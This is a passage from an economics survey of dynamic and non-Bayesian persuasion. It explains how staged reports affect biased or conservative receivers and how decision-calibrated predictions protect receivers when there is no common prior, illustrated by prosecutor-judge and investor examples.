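A Bayesian receiver ends up with the same belief however the sender divides the evidence, so the sender gains nothing by releasing it gradually. Kobayashi (2026), in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, asks which other updating rules have this property. The result covers systematic distortions that meet some regularity conditions and under which proof leads to the same belief whatever the prior was. Among these, timing is irrelevant in every problem if and only if the rule is divisible, as Grether's is when d = 1.

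When d is below 1, the prosecutor can gain by giving the base-rate-neglecting judge a report that contains no information before he gives her the real one. With c = 1 and d = 0.5, she discounts her prior when she receives the empty report, and her belief that the defendant is guilty rises from 30% to 40%. She discounts again when the real report arrives. One empty report raises the prosecutor's conviction rate from 76% to 87%, a second raises it to 93%, and enough of them bring it as close to 100% as he likes.

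Kobayashi regards outcomes this extreme as unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of stages or using another rule. Troutman and Shanteau's empty sample did have a small effect of this kind, but nobody would expect a judge's belief to approach 50% because a prosecutor repeatedly gave her blank pages.

*Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2026) studies how a sender can persuade in stages when receivers never become certain after one report but eventually do if he keeps repeating it. Conservative judges are such receivers. A judge with g = 0.2 won't convict after a single proof of guilt, which raises her belief that the defendant is guilty from 30% to 44%. A second proof raises it to 55%, which is enough for her to convict, so revealing the truth twice raises the conviction rate from zero to 30%.

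The prosecutor can also keep investigating after a result that favours the defendant. Against a judge with g = 0.5, his best single investigation clears 57% of defendants, all of them innocent, but the judge still gives each of them a 15% probability of guilt. If he then orders a second test that is positive for every guilty person and for 3% of innocent ones, a positive result raises her probability of guilt to 50%. The second test increases his overall conviction rate from 42.9% to 44.6%, and further tests would add a little more.

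Azrieli and Das prove that stages help in every problem with two actions and a sender who always wants the same one if and only if the receiver's prior always lies within the range spanned by the beliefs an investigation might give her. With two states, this means no investigation can move her belief in the same direction whatever it finds.

A sender can gain by reporting in stages even when a single report would not help. Suppose a firm wants an investor's estimate of a project's chance of success to be as high as possible on average. Her estimate starts at 50%, and her g is 0.5. A single report can't change the average, just as it couldn't if she were Bayesian. But the firm can reveal the truth once if it is bad and twice if it is good. Bad news lowers her estimate to 25%, while good news raises it to 75% the first time and 87.5% the second. Her average estimate is then about 56%.

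If the project is bad, no series of reports can raise her average estimate above 50%, so the overall average can't exceed 75%. Similarly, a conservative judge's average belief in guilt can't rise above 30% among innocent defendants, so at most 60% of them can end up at 50% or more. The prosecutor therefore can't get her to convict more than 72% of all defendants, however many stages he uses.

A sender who persuades in stages need not be manipulating the receiver. A doctor who wants only what is best for an overcautious patient may have to repeat a clear result before the patient will act on it.

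Finding the sender's best plan becomes much harder because concavification no longer applies. Suppose a judge with g = 0.5 starts at 50% and sees one incriminating and one exonerating report, each from a test that is right 75% of the time. The correct posterior is 50% in either order, but she ends up at 49% if the incriminating report comes first and 51% if it comes last, so the order decides the verdict.

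These results also assume that the judge treats her belief after each report as the prior for the next. If she remembered all the reports, updated correctly and applied her bias once at the end, sending the reports in stages would make no difference. Azrieli and Das cite a 2025 experiment by Sarnoff in which, for many people, the latest stated belief wasn't enough to predict their response to the next piece of evidence. Advising a sender on timing therefore requires knowing more about the receiver than the value of g.

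### Persuasion without a common prior

In all these models, the sender knows the receiver's prior and usually shares it. Modibo Camara, Jason Hartline and Aleck Johnsen tried to remove this assumption in *Mechanisms for a No-Regret Agent* (2020) by looking at repeated decisions. They replaced the common prior with a requirement that the agent have little regret about its past choices.

*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) applies a related idea to persuasion. The sender learns from past data to predict an outcome and publishes a prediction for each new case. Receivers act as if the predictions were true. The predictions must be decision calibrated, meaning they are right on average over all the cases in which they lead a receiver to take the same action.

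For example, suppose 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor publishes a probability of guilt for each defendant, and the judge convicts whenever it is at least 50%. If the prosecutor says 50% for 60 defendants, including all 30 who are guilty, and zero for the rest, his predictions are calibrated. If he said 50% for 76 defendants, only 39% of them would be guilty and he would fail the calibration test. Calibration therefore limits him to the same 60% conviction rate that he could get from a Bayesian judge.

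If the judge follows calibrated predictions, she has no swap regret, which means that she couldn't have done better by replacing every conviction with an acquittal, or every acquittal with a conviction. She can do this without knowing that 30% of defendants are guilty and without updating her beliefs, so it doesn't matter whether she would neglect base rates when updating.

*Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* gives an efficient method for learning decision-calibrated predictions that are good for the sender. With one receiver, the sender does as well as a Bayesian sender who knows the prior exactly.

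The receiver's protection depends on the predictions being calibrated, so somebody has to make sure that they are. This is feasible for a lender's default forecasts, because anyone with the records can compare them with what borrowers did. It is much harder for a prosecutor, because a court seldom finds out later which of the people it convicted were innocent.
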